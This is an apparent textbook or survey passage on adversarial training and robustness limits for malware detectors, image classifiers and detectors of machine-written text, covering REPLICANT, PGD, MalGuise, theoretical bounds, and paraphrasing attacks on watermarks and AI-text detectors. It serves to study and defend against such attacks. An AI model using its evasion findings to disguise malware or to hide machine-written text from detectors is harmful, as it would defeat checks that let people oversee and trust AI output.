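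When the agent could make up to 1,000 changes, it evaded the original detector 73.8 percent of the time. Training on gradient-based changes, which mostly corrected mistakes on reports that no attacker could produce, left this rate almost the same, at 72.2 percent. Training on feasible changes reduced it to zero. With up to 2,000 changes, the agent evaded the original detector 80.2 percent of the time, the one trained on gradient-based changes 71.8 percent, and the one trained on feasible changes 1.6 percent.

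Neither kind of training reduced accuracy on unaltered programs, which stayed at about 99 percent. The data may explain this more than the method does. The malware came from only three families, chosen because they act maliciously even without an internet connection, and a detector that separates them so easily can adapt to attacks without losing accuracy. The attackers also could not rewrite the malware's source code, as its real author could.

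Tsingenopoulos and colleagues edited the reports directly in this experiment rather than modifying programs and running them to produce new reports. Editing took about 45 hours, whereas running each modified program for 150 seconds would have made one training session last about seven years. They point out that this favours defenders, who only need to know what a feasible change would do to the features, while an attacker needs a program that runs.

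Unrealistic changes can sometimes be useful for training. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) compared them with realistic changes in three fields. Using unrealistic changes could save a lot of time, since a PGD example for the paper's malware detector took 0.002 seconds to make and a realistic altered program took 45 seconds.

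For detectors of botnet traffic (messages between hijacked computers), training with PGD stopped every realistic attack in all three datasets. Without this training, the realistic attack always succeeded on one dataset but succeeded less than a third of the time on the other two, so only the first was a hard test. For a classifier of offensive tweets, the realistic attack replaced words with synonyms and cut accuracy to 11.6 percent. Training on misspelled words raised accuracy under this attack to 19.2 percent, and training on synonyms raised it to 43.2 percent. Using four times as many misspellings did not close the gap. For Windows malware detectors, training on unrealistic examples gave little or no protection.

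To find out why, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared the directions each attack moved the examples. In the botnet data, PGD and the realistic attack moved examples in nearly the same direction. In the malware data, the directions differed, and the unrealistic changes were also much smaller. A shared direction was not enough by itself. Misspellings and synonyms also moved sentences in similar directions, but synonyms moved them to a wider range of places.

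### What training does to the weights

The small linear detector from the earlier examples, which flags any file that scores above 0, shows what training changes. The attacker can again add four harmless features to the malicious file. For simplicity, we count the file's suspicious features as one. Suppose the training software uses an old, simple rule that adds 0.1 to the weight of every feature in a malicious file whenever the detector misses it. The worst version of the file contains all four harmless features, so each round raises five weights.

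| Stage | Suspicious weight | Harmless weights | Score of worst version | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 3.0 | −1.5, −1.0, −0.8, −0.3 | −0.6 | missed |
| after round 1 | 3.1 | −1.4, −0.9, −0.7, −0.2 | −0.1 | missed |
| after round 2 | 3.2 | −1.3, −0.8, −0.6, −0.1 | 0.4 | caught |

Two rounds are enough to catch all sixteen versions. Each harmless feature now helps the attacker less, but it also helps honest programs less. Suppose a backup program has the three strongest harmless features and the same suspicious features as the malware, because it also reads and rewrites thousands of files. It scored −0.3 before training and passed, but it now scores 0.5 and the detector flags it.

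More training cannot solve this, because the backup program has exactly the same features as one of the altered malicious files, so the detector must treat them alike. The defender could raise the threshold to 0.5 to let the backup program through. The worst version of the malware would then escape detection again, and so would any unaltered malware with a score between 0 and 0.5 that the old detector caught. In general, the accuracy a defender must give up depends on how much benign and altered malicious inputs overlap.

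### Fifteen rounds against a learning attacker

*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test of adversarial training on malware. The test used 224,965 Android apps that appeared on Google Play between 2021 and 2024, about 10 percent of them malicious. An app counted as malware if at least two antivirus scanners on the VirusTotal website flagged it. The detectors were trained on apps from 2021 or 2022, and the attackers then tried to disguise malware from the next two years.

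Two of the seven detectors, DREBIN's original model and Sec-SVM, were linear. One was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. The other four, DeepDrebin, RAMDA, HCC and DRMD, were neural networks with different training methods. For the training experiments, all seven used DREBIN's features, cut to the 10,000 most useful.

Attackers could insert pieces of code from benign apps, as in the experiments of Pierazzi and colleagues. McFadden and colleagues had 3,143 pieces that changed at least one of these features, and they calculated each piece's effect in advance. Two attackers used the same pieces and differed only in how they chose among them:

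- APG, a greedy attacker based on the work of Pierazzi and colleagues, ranks the pieces by how much each contributes to a benign verdict and adds them in that order.
- REPLICANT is an agent that learns from many apps which piece to add next, given the features an app already has. In the version for adversarial training, it sees the detector's score after every insertion and earns a reward for lowering it.

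REPLICANT outperformed APG even when both attacks had much less information. In a separate test, the attackers practised on a substitute detector and received only verdicts from the target. With at most 20 queries per app, REPLICANT evaded the target 78.8 percent of the time and APG 65.2 percent, averaged over 1,764 pairings of substitute and target.

Each of the 15 training rounds began with a new REPLICANT agent, which learned to attack the current version of the detector. McFadden and colleagues collected every altered app that evaded the detector at any time while the agent was learning, then retrained the detector on them. They hardened a second set of detectors the same way, using examples from APG.

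As the detectors improved, the agents found fewer examples, falling from 16,209 in the first round to 1,717 in the fifth. To compensate, McFadden and colleagues doubled the length of the agents' training every five rounds. In round 11, agents with the longer training found 3,444 new evasive apps, while agents in a comparison run with the original amount of training found 88. A defender who had seen only the results from the shorter training might have concluded that the detector had almost no weaknesses left.

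After 15 rounds, each detector faced both attackers, which had full access to its scores. The table gives attack success rates in percent, followed by each detector's F1 score in the first month after training. F1 combines the share of malware a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 100.

| Detector | REPLICANT-trained: REPLICANT attacks | REPLICANT-trained: APG attacks | APG-trained: REPLICANT attacks | APG-trained: APG attacks | F1, no adversarial training | F1, REPLICANT-trained | F1, APG-trained |
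|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN (linear) | 9.8 | 10.1 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 81.7 | 73.7 | 80.7 |
| Sec-SVM (linear) | 8.9 | 9.3 | 48.4 | 49.3 | 78.7 | 60.8 | 68.3 |
| Random forest | 1.9 | 3.7 | 77.4 | 7.8 | 83.3 | 81.8 | 84.0 |
| DeepDrebin | 7.2 | 17.2 | 12.1 | 13.6 | 79.4 | 80.1 | 81.3 |
| RAMDA | 16.0 | 14.0 | 86.9 | 19.6 | 80.9 | 79.6 | 77.5 |
| HCC | 18.2 | 51.2 | 25.7 | 46.6 | 82.3 | 81.7 | 77.6 |
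| DRMD | 7.6 | 8.8 | 86.4 | 12.2 | 76.8 | 65.9 | 71.3 |
| Mean | 9.9 | 16.3 | 62.4 | 35.6 | 80.4 | 74.8 | 77.3 |

Detectors trained against REPLICANT let through 9.9 percent of its attacks on average, and 16.3 percent of attacks by APG, which was not used in their training. HCC accounts for most of the difference. Detectors trained against APG let through 35.6 percent of APG's attacks and 62.4 percent of REPLICANT's.

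McFadden and colleagues attribute this to variety in the training examples. APG always takes the most effective pieces first, so its examples use a small part of the collection, and a detector can learn to recognise them without becoming harder to evade in other ways. The random forest is the clearest case, stopping more than nine in ten of APG's attacks but fewer than a quarter of REPLICANT's. A learning agent tries many ways to evade the detector, and training on its attempts blocks more of them. Variety may not be the only reason, since the agents also supplied many versions of each app, and the experiment does not separate the effect of variety from that of the number of versions.

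Training against REPLICANT lowered average F1 from 80.4 to 74.8, but most of the loss came from three of the seven detectors. Those three lost between 8 and 18 points, while the other four lost at most 1.5, and one of them, DeepDrebin, gained slightly. Two of the three that lost most are linear, as the toy example would suggest. A linear detector can weaken a disguise only by giving the same features less weight in every app, whereas a more flexible model can learn that a feature indicates a benign app in some combinations but not in others. The third, DRMD, is a neural network and lost almost 11 points, so linearity explains only part of the pattern.

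A defender may have to choose between F1 and robustness, as the linear DREBIN model shows. Training it against REPLICANT lowered F1 by 8 points and cut that attacker's success rate to 9.8 percent. Training it against APG lowered F1 by only 1 point but gave it no protection. A defender cannot detect such a failure by measuring F1 on ordinary apps. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* describes a similar case, in which F1 stayed stable during poisoning tests while detection of altered malware collapsed.

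### When attackers gain new modifications

In these tests the attackers used the same pieces of code during and after training. McFadden and colleagues repeated the experiment with half the collection withheld from training. They then attacked the hardened detectors six times, first with only the pieces used in training and then with another tenth of the full collection each time, until the attackers had all of it.

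REPLICANT evaded the detectors hardened against it 8.7 percent of the time when it used only the pieces from training, and 91.3 percent of the time when it used the full collection. Against detectors hardened with APG, its success rate rose from 49.5 to 96.1 percent. Training on REPLICANT's varied attacks remained the better choice at every stage, but its advantage shrank from about 41 percentage points to 5.

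The detectors could have learned to resist the full collection. When training included all of it, REPLICANT succeeded only 9.9 percent of the time using the same collection. The new pieces were also the same kind of benign code as the earlier ones, gathered in the same way. The detectors had learned to rely less on the particular features in the adversarial training examples, but had learned little about inserted code in general.

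The toy detector fails in the same way. After two rounds of training, the worst-case version of the malicious file scores 0.4. Suppose the attacker then finds two more harmless features, weighted −0.4 and −0.2, which never appeared in a training attack and so kept their full weights. Adding both brings the score to −0.2, and the file gets through.

### Two attacks with little in common

In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino tested two attacks that alter different things, whereas McFadden's two attackers shared a set of changes. Their target was AdvDA, a Windows malware detector that converts each program file into a picture and classifies it with an image-recognition network. Its operator updates it every month with 500 newly labelled files. The malware dated from March to December 2024, and the researchers tested the detector over five monthly updates.

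One attack, PGD, had full access to the detector and could change every pixel of the picture by up to 2 or up to 8 brightness levels out of 255. It did not have to produce a program that matched the altered picture. The other attack, MalGuise, modified real program files. It rerouted some of a program's internal function calls through added code that did nothing, and used the detector's scores to choose which calls to change.

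The table shows the main results in percent, averaged over the five updates and three false positive rates between 0.5 and 2 percent. "Older files" are the malware from March to May that AdvDA learns from at every update.

| Adversarial training | PGD success, up to 2 levels | PGD success, up to 8 levels | MalGuise success | Unaltered malware caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100 | 100 | 12.9 | 70.3 |
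| PGD, up to 2 levels | 3.2 | 75.9 | 13.8 | 66.6 |
| PGD, up to 8 levels | 1.2 | 12.1 | 10.2 | 57.5 |
| MalGuise, new files only | 100 | 100 | 5.1 | 70.0 |
| MalGuise, new and older files | 100 | 100 | 3.2 | 31.3 |

Each defence worked against the attack it was trained on. PGD training cut the success rate of the weaker PGD attack from 100 to 3.2 percent. MalGuise training on new files cut that attack's success rate from 12.9 to 5.1 percent, with almost no loss in ordinary detection. Extending MalGuise training to older files lowered the rate by another two percentage points, but the detector then caught fewer than a third of unaltered malicious files, and each update took 18 hours instead of 46 minutes.

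Training a detector on one attack did not protect it against the other. PGD always evaded the detectors trained on MalGuise. The evidence that PGD training fails against MalGuise is weaker. MalGuise seldom succeeded even against the undefended detector, and its results varied a lot from month to month, so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed. Li, Akil and Bertino think the image-recognition network happened to smooth over MalGuise's small, local changes. MalGuise evaded MalConv, a detector that reads a file's raw bytes, more than 90 percent of the time.

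Adversarial training can also fail to protect against a larger version of the same attack. Training against PGD changes of up to 2 levels stopped almost all PGD attacks of that size, but three quarters succeeded when the limit rose to 8 levels.

In McFadden's study, by contrast, training against REPLICANT also gave good protection from an unseen attacker, APG. Both attackers chose from the same pieces of code, so training on a wide range of combinations had already covered most of what APG could do. The changes that PGD and MalGuise make barely overlap. Dyrmishi's results fit this explanation. Training on one synonym attack protected text classifiers about equally well from another synonym attack, which picked its words differently.

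### What "robust" can mean

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues define robustness relative to the attacker's capabilities. A detector is p-robust to a set of capabilities C if the best possible attacker with those capabilities fails with probability p. Testing with any particular attacker gives only an upper limit on p, so p might be below 1 even where their agent never succeeded.

By this measure, McFadden's detectors trained on half the collection were on average at most 91.3 percent robust to that half and at most 8.7 percent robust to the whole. (The two figures add up to 100 by coincidence.) The detectors and their parameters were the same in both cases, so the result depends on C, and calling such a detector "robust" without naming C is incomplete. Li, Akil and Bertino accordingly treat robustness as a property of a "model-threat pairing".

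The obvious remedy is to add more changes to C. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues advise defenders to train on every change that attackers can make, and on no others, because training on irrelevant changes can make a model more vulnerable to the relevant ones. This advice is sound, but it assumes that the defender can list the changes. In McFadden's experiment, a defender who knew half of the changes would have had good test results but very little protection from an attacker who knew the other half.

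For attacks as different as PGD and MalGuise, Li, Akil and Bertino also suggest training a separate detector against each and flagging a file if either detector flags it, but they have not tested this. An adaptive attacker would have to evade both detectors at once, and the failures of two-model defences showed that this is sometimes only slightly harder than evading one. False alarms would also add up. If each detector wrongly flagged 1 percent of benign files, the pair would flag up to 2 percent.

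McFadden and colleagues conclude that defenders must keep repeating adversarial training as attackers find new modifications, and a three-year simulation with changing apps also supported regular repetition. Repeating the training closes a gap only after the defender has learned of the new modification. Until then, the success rate from the last test reflects only the attacker's earlier methods.

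## Mathematical limits on robust detection

Many of the detectors described so far failed because attackers made changes that their training did not cover. Adversarially trained models can still fail often even when the defender knows exactly which changes to expect. Mądry and colleagues trained and tested their CIFAR-10 classifier on the same perturbation set, and a 20-step attack still made it misclassify more than half of the images.

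Such a shortfall can have three causes. The features that make a model accurate may be easy for an attacker to change. The defender may lack the data or computing power to find a robust model, even though one exists. Or the classes may overlap, so that the same input can belong to either and no model can always be right. More training data can help with the second problem if the defender lacks data, but it cannot make a fragile feature reliable or separate overlapping classes.

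### Accurate features that an attacker can flip

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a small mathematical example in which accuracy and robustness conflict. Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two kinds of features:

- One strong feature equals y with probability p, say 0.95, and −y otherwise.
- Each of d weak features is a random number from a bell curve with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

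A single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label, but the average of many is very accurate. Suppose d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. For an input labelled +1, the average of the weak features has a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.01. It is therefore positive 99.9 percent of the time, while the strong feature is right only 95 percent of the time.

Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06. Lowering each weak feature by 0.06 moves its mean from 0.03 to −0.03, so the weak features look exactly as they would for an input labelled −1. The strong feature is always near +1 or −1, so such a small change cannot flip its sign. A model that averages the weak features is then right about 0.1 percent of the time, while a model that uses only the strong feature is still right 95 percent of the time.

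Tsipras and colleagues prove that no way of combining the features avoids this conflict. Let u be the model's error rate when both kinds of features point to the true label. Let v be its error rate when the weak features point to the true label and the strong feature points to the wrong one. Both rates are averages over the two labels. Without an attack,

standard error = p·u + (1−p)·v

Suppose the attacker flips the weak features. If the strong feature is correct, the input now looks like one from the other class whose strong feature happens to be wrong. The model assigns such inputs to that other class except when it errs, so it gets the attacked input right with probability v. If the strong feature is wrong, everything now points to the wrong label, and the model is right with probability u. So under this attack,

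robust accuracy = p·v + (1−p)·u

Multiplying the standard error by p/(1−p) turns its second term into p·v. Because p is at least one half, the first term becomes at least (1−p)·u. A model with standard accuracy of at least 1−δ therefore has robust accuracy of at most δp/(1−p), which is 19δ when p = 0.95.

| Standard accuracy (%) | Highest possible robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 99.9 | 1.9 |
| 99 | 19 |
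| 98 | 38 |
| 96 | 76 |
| 95 | 95 |

A model that uses only the strong feature achieves the accuracies in the last row of the table. Tsipras and colleagues also trained a common type of linear classifier in a setting where the weak features are slightly stronger, and showed that ordinary training produces over 99 percent standard accuracy but under 1 percent robust accuracy. In the same setting, adversarial training gives the weak features no weight, and both accuracies are 95 percent.

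The same algebra gives a limit for detectors, where the attacker changes only malicious inputs. A disguised malicious file with a correct strong feature looks just like a benign file whose strong feature is wrong, so the detector must flag both or neither. The share of disguised malware it catches is therefore at most its false positive rate times p/(1−p). With p = 0.95 and a false positive rate of 1 percent, it catches at most 19 percent of disguised malware. The backup program in the earlier example had the same problem, because its features matched those of a disguised malicious file.

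### Whether real data has this conflict

The theorem assumes that the attacker can shift every weak feature by twice its average signal. An attacker who could shift only a quarter of them would lower their average from 0.03 to 0.015, and a model that used the average would still be right about 93 percent of the time. The theorem also assumes that the strong feature is imperfect and that the attacker cannot change it. If the strong feature were always correct, a model could ignore the weak features without losing accuracy.

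Experiments on images fit the theory. When Tsipras and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way, it classified 92.2 percent of unaltered images correctly. Adversarial training lowered this to 89.6 percent when each pixel could change by 2 brightness levels out of 255, to 86.5 percent at 4 levels and to 79.6 percent at 8. Adding unaltered images to each training batch at 8 levels raised accuracy on unaltered images by 5 points but lowered robust accuracy by 4 points.

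They also trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten fives from sevens, using only the pixels most closely related to the label. Ordinary training on these pixels produced a more robust classifier than adversarial training on the whole image. As they added less informative pixels, standard accuracy rose and robustness fell.

Adversarial training does not always lower accuracy. It made digit classifiers more accurate when there were few training examples, because the altered images served as extra data. It also makes some recommenders more accurate.

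The main objection to the theory is that real classes may be far enough apart to avoid the conflict. If any two inputs from different classes differ by more than 2ε, no altered input can be within ε of both classes. A model could then label every input with its nearest class and always be right. People seem to do something similar, since they can tell a cat from a lorry even when every pixel is slightly wrong. Tsipras and colleagues reply that even if such a model exists, current models may get part of their accuracy from fragile features, and they lose that part when training stops them from using those features.

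Measuring distances in a dataset cannot show whether a rule can be both accurate and robust on new examples. Examples from Tsipras and colleagues' model are also far apart. With 10,000 weak features, two examples almost always differ by more than 4 on at least one feature, while the attacker can change each feature by only 0.06. A rule that is accurate and robust on those examples therefore exists, but the theorem implies that it will fail on new ones. The objection is also weaker for malware than for photographs, because an author who adds enough benign code can give a malicious program the same features as a benign one.

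### When there is too little data

A robust model may exist but need more examples to learn than a non-robust one. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied two classes of data with d features. Each feature has a mean of about 1 in size, with opposite signs in the two classes. The features also contain random noise with a standard deviation of roughly d^(1/4), so with 10,000 features the noise is up to about ten times as large as the mean.

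A single labelled example is enough to learn a classifier that is right 99 percent of the time. The classifier uses the example's features as weights, multiplies each feature of a new input by the matching weight, and adds up the products. The noise mostly cancels out over thousands of features.

An attacker can prevent this cancellation. The weights consist mostly of noise, and shifting each feature by ε in the direction its weight makes harmful adds up thousands of small errors that all point the same way. Averaging n examples reduces the noise in the weights by a factor of √n. Schmidt and colleagues show that a robust classifier needs about

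n ≈ ε²·√d

examples, up to a constant. They also prove that no learning method can manage with far fewer. With 100 times as many features, a defender needs about ten times as many examples for robustness, while ordinary accuracy still takes only one. Unlike in Tsipras and colleagues' example, enough data eventually produces a model that is both accurate and robust.

In Schmidt and colleagues' second example, every feature is +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to become robust. But rounding each feature to the nearer of the two values removes small changes, and one example is then enough. This helps explain why researchers made early progress on handwritten digits, whose pixels are mostly black or white. Rounding does not help a malware detector that records which features are present, because attackers change a feature all the way from 0 to 1.

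Schmidt and colleagues also found signs of a data shortage in CIFAR-10. An adversarially trained network classified almost all attacked training images correctly, but only 47 percent of attacked test images.

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that training for longer makes this worse. Ordinary networks usually improve, or at least do no worse, with more training. In adversarial training, the loss on attacked training images kept falling while the error on attacked test images began to rise, which Rice and colleagues call robust overfitting. The table shows the percentage of attacked test images that their networks misclassified. Each pixel could change by up to 8 levels, or 4 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

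| Dataset | Lowest error during training | Error at the end |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 39.0 | 45.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2 | 51.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9 | 78.6 |
| ImageNet | 62.7 | 85.5 |

The best remedy Rice and colleagues found was to stop training early, when error on a separate set of attacked images is lowest. Stopping early also erased most of the apparent progress since Mądry and colleagues' work. TRADES, a newer method, had a published error of 43.4 percent on CIFAR-10, and Mądry's method reached 43.2 percent when Rice and colleagues stopped it early. In their rerun of TRADES, error rose from 44.1 to 50.6 percent when training continued to the end.

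### How far more data and computing power can go

If the problem is a shortage of data, generating more should help. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested this with artificial CIFAR-10 images made by image generators. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million images and fitted the results to

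loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of images. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, but E remains at any size. Better artificial images lowered E.

Using the formula to choose sizes, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network that classified 73.71 percent of attacked images correctly, about 3 points more than the previous best. The formula also predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90 percent, even with unlimited perfect images. Reaching that level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. These estimates are rough because they extend the formula far beyond the experiments, which used about 10^22 operations in total.

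To find out why accuracy would stop at 90 percent, three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that their best network got wrong, and also showed them to GPT-4, a language model that can read images. They judged that 727 of these images no longer showed the object in the original label. Some had become ambiguous, and others clearly showed a different object, such as a deer where the label said horse. Assuming that people would get every other test image right, average human accuracy would be 90.46 percent, close to the predicted limit. Three team members are a small and not very independent sample, but their judgments suggest that the attack's size limit is loose enough to let it change what some pictures show, which makes the classes overlap for those images.

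Claims about the effect of model size also depend on the attack. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that the attack success rate fell by about 13 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. That figure is an average over random changes, masks and image corruptions, so it is weak evidence of how well larger models resist an adaptive attacker.

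### The RobustBench leaderboard

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues maintain *RobustBench*, the main public ranking of robust image classifiers. They test models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and accept better attacks from outside researchers. To keep the scores reliable, they exclude kinds of defence that often rely on gradient masking. The table gives the best robust model for each dataset, with the same size limits as in Rice and colleagues' tests. It also includes an ordinary network where RobustBench lists one.

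| Dataset | Best robust model, unaltered images (%) | Best robust model, attacked images (%) | Ordinary network, unaltered images (%) | Ordinary network, attacked images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.68 | 73.71 | 94.78 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.22 | 42.66 | – | – |
| ImageNet | 78.62 | 59.68 | 76.52 | 0 |

Bartoldson and colleagues' network still held first place on CIFAR-10 in June 2026, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). The ranking receives few new entries, though, and its newest models date from 2024. A rival, MeanSparse, scores 75.28 percent against AutoAttack, but RobustBench lists it at 73.10 percent, probably because another attack succeeded on more images.

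The table understates how much accuracy is lost to robustness, showing almost no loss on CIFAR-10 and a gain on ImageNet. Its robust models are larger than the ordinary ones, and the CIFAR-10 model was also trained on hundreds of millions of artificial images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 184 robust models from RobustBench with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. On unaltered images, the robust models were less accurate by an average of 7.6 percentage points for CIFAR-10, 8.5 for ImageNet and 17.5 for CIFAR-100. About half of the comparisons used a similar design because no figure existed for the exact one. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap fell to 14 points and the others hardly changed. Only two robust models were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, each by 0.4 points.

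These gaps show that robustness still reduces accuracy, but not how much of the loss is unavoidable. Either fragile features or a shortage of data would produce such a gap. The average accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.6 percent in 2019 to 77.4 percent in 2024, so better methods and larger models can at least reduce the loss.

### What image results mean for other detectors

The percentages do not carry over to malware, fraud or spam. The robust accuracy of 73.71 percent applies only to one set of small photographs and one limit on pixel changes, not to other changes to the same photographs. In an example from Croce and colleagues, an ordinary network correctly classified 74.4 percent of images with heavy artificial fog, while three adversarially trained networks correctly classified between 22.0 and 38.8 percent. However, adversarial training helps on average across many kinds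 of corruption.

The predicted limit near 90 percent does not carry over either. It exists partly because changing a picture enough changes what it shows. A program that still steals passwords after an attacker modifies it is malicious however benign its features look, so its label is not in doubt. A detector that could observe everything the program does might catch it every time, but one that only reads a list of features may be unable to distinguish it from legitimate software.

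The reasoning behind the image results applies beyond images. If a detector gets its accuracy from many features that attackers can change, it has to lose some of that accuracy to become robust, and McFadden and colleagues' malware detectors did lose some on average. Defenders of any system can also check for robust overfitting by measuring attack success on held-out examples during training.

### Text that could have either author

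The classes of human-written and machine-written text overlap even without an attacker. Malware differs from legitimate software in what it does, but a machine-written sentence can be identical to one that a person wrote. Developers train language models to imitate human writing, so the overlap tends to grow as the models improve.

In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) used this observation to derive a limit on how well any detector can perform. The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV) between machine and human text. TV is the largest difference, over all sets of texts, between the probability that a machine's text falls in the set and the probability that a person's does. It is 0 if the two sources write each text equally often and 1 if they never write the same text.

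The texts that a detector flags also form a set. The share of machine texts it catches can therefore exceed its false positive rate by at most TV:

share caught ≤ false positive rate + TV

The usual summary of a detector's performance is AUROC, the probability that a random machine text scores higher than a random human text. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for one that guesses. It equals the area under the curve that plots the share caught against the false positive rate. The curve can start no higher than TV and rise no faster than a straight line until it reaches 1. The area under that line gives the limit:

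AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If TV is 0.2, the best possible AUROC is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68.

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Most machine text caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

The last column matters more to a school that wants to avoid accusing honest students. Even with an almost perfect AUROC of 0.995, a detector can miss 9 percent of machine text at this setting, and real detectors may miss much more because the limit in that column is not always achievable.

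The theorem does not give the size of TV for real writing, and nobody can measure it directly because there are far too many possible texts. Sadasivan and colleagues present simulations and estimates in which more advanced models have a smaller TV, but these are only suggestive. TV also depends on which people's writing and which machine text the detector has to tell apart. An attacker can reduce it, for example by training a model to imitate a particular group's writing.

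### Collecting more text for each decision

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the theorem but argue that it is too pessimistic for many practical uses. The theorem limits what a detector can learn from one text, but an operator checking whether a social media account is a bot can read hundreds of its posts.

Suppose 60 percent of machine-written posts and 40 percent of human posts have some trait. A detector that flags every post with the trait catches 60 percent of machine posts but wrongly flags 40 percent of human ones. If it instead flags accounts where most of 101 posts have the trait, it catches about 98 percent of bots and wrongly flags about 2 percent of people. If the shares were 55 and 45 percent, the detector would need about 400 posts per account to do as well, because halving the gap from 20 to 10 percentage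 points quadruples the number of posts required.

In general, Chakraborty and colleagues find that n independent texts are enough to reach an AUROC of a when n is of the order of

(1/TV²)·log(1/(1−a))

So unless human and machine writing are identical, enough text always makes detection possible in principle.

This reply works well for bot accounts but not for a teacher with a single essay. An essay has many sentences, but they share a topic and style, so each new one adds less information than an independent text would. A bot's operator can also make detection harder by having people write half of the account's posts. Then 50 percent of the posts have the trait instead of 60, which halves the difference from an ordinary human account, and the detector again needs about four times as many posts.

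Detectors also need a different threshold for each length of text. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) explains that a threshold with a 1 percent false positive rate on passages of 200 tokens (words or parts of words) can have a very different rate on passages of 20 tokens. If the score is an average over independent tokens, its random variation is about three times as large for the shorter passages. If the scores are also bell-shaped and their mean stays the same, the false positive rate would rise from 1 percent to about 23 percent. If the mean shifts with length, the rate may fall, in which case the detector misses more machine text. The paper proposes that detectors give no verdict when a text is too short.

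### Detectors under paraphrasing

The simplest way to disguise machine-written text is to have another language model rewrite it. Sadasivan and colleagues tested this in 2023 on news passages of about 300 tokens, with up to five rounds of rewriting. One target was a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that the language model creates by favouring certain words. At a 1 percent false positive rate, rewriting cut detection of watermarked text from 99.3 to 9.7 percent, and cut detection by a detector that OpenAI had trained on examples from 100 to 60 percent. Human raters gave 89 percent of the rewritten passages high marks for grammar and quality, and about 70 percent high marks for preserving the content.

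Newer watermark detectors withstand rewriting better. *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.912 after eight rounds of rewriting, by which point the text had lost much of its meaning and quality. A detector with this AUROC can still miss many texts. If the scores followed two bell curves of equal width, it would catch only about a third of machine text at a 1 percent false positive rate. Watermark detection also works only on text from models that add a watermark.

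Detectors that do not rely on a watermark have had mixed results. In *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), paraphrasing failed to fool Fast-DetectGPT, a detector that measures how predictable a text is to a language model. Its AUROC was 0.95 on unaltered text and 0.96 on paraphrased text, because paraphrasing made the text look more machine-like. The researchers then tried paraphrasing as a defence, reasoning that an attacker cannot control the output of the defender's paraphraser. Rewriting each document five times before scoring it lowered AUROC to 0.81 on unaltered text and 0.77 on attacked text, because it removed most of the difference between the human and machine documents. The test used only 100 documents of each kind, but the drop is large.

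Paraphrasing still works against detectors set to allow fewer false positives. *NormDetect* (2026), a paper on screening web pages and reviews, argues for a false positive rate of about 0.1 percent because a person wrongly flagged can lose a review or an account. One attack it tests replaces letters with identical-looking ones from other alphabets, which a detector can undo by converting the letters back before scoring the text. Even with this repair, the detector missed half of the machine-written text under attacks such as paraphrasing, which leave nothing to convert back.

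Text written partly by a person and partly by a machine is hard to classify even when nobody intends to evade detection. *C-HAT-Bench* (2026) tested detectors on Chinese text at false positive rates of 1, 5 and 10 percent. At 1 percent, the best detectors did fairly well on text written entirely by a machine, but generally worse when a machine had rewritten a text or filled in parts of it. Detectors caught more of this mixed text at the higher rates, though results remained uneven. The correct label for such text is also unclear, since a person who asks a model to polish a draft may reasonably consider the result their own.

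Adversarial training has produced better results for spam, another kind of text detection. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) trained spam filters built from language models of several sizes against a search that uses gradients to choose words. This brought the attack success rate below the target of 10 percent, even though the test attack ran for twice as many steps as the longest one in training. A model ten times as large needed about four times as much computation to reach this target. Training on random words instead did not reach it at any model size.

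Spam filters have an advantage that detectors of machine-written text lack. A spammer has to advertise something, and a filter can learn to recognise the advertisement whatever words surround it. Someone disguising a machine-written essay only has to keep its meaning, which a person could also have expressed. If a detector learns to flag the rewritten versions, it will also flag some essays by people who write that way.

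## Certified detectors

A certificate for an input x proves that f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in the perturbation set of x, where f is the model's verdict. No attack limited to that set can change the verdict. Attack success rates measured against adversarially trained detectors do not give this guarantee, because they depend on which attacks the tester ran, and a better attack could raise them.

The toy detector from the earlier examples already has a certificate. After two rounds of adversarial training, the malicious file with all four harmless additions scored 0.4, and every other version scored higher. Adding up five weights proves that none of the sixteen versions gets through. Neural networks need more elaborate proofs because the effect of one feature depends on the others.

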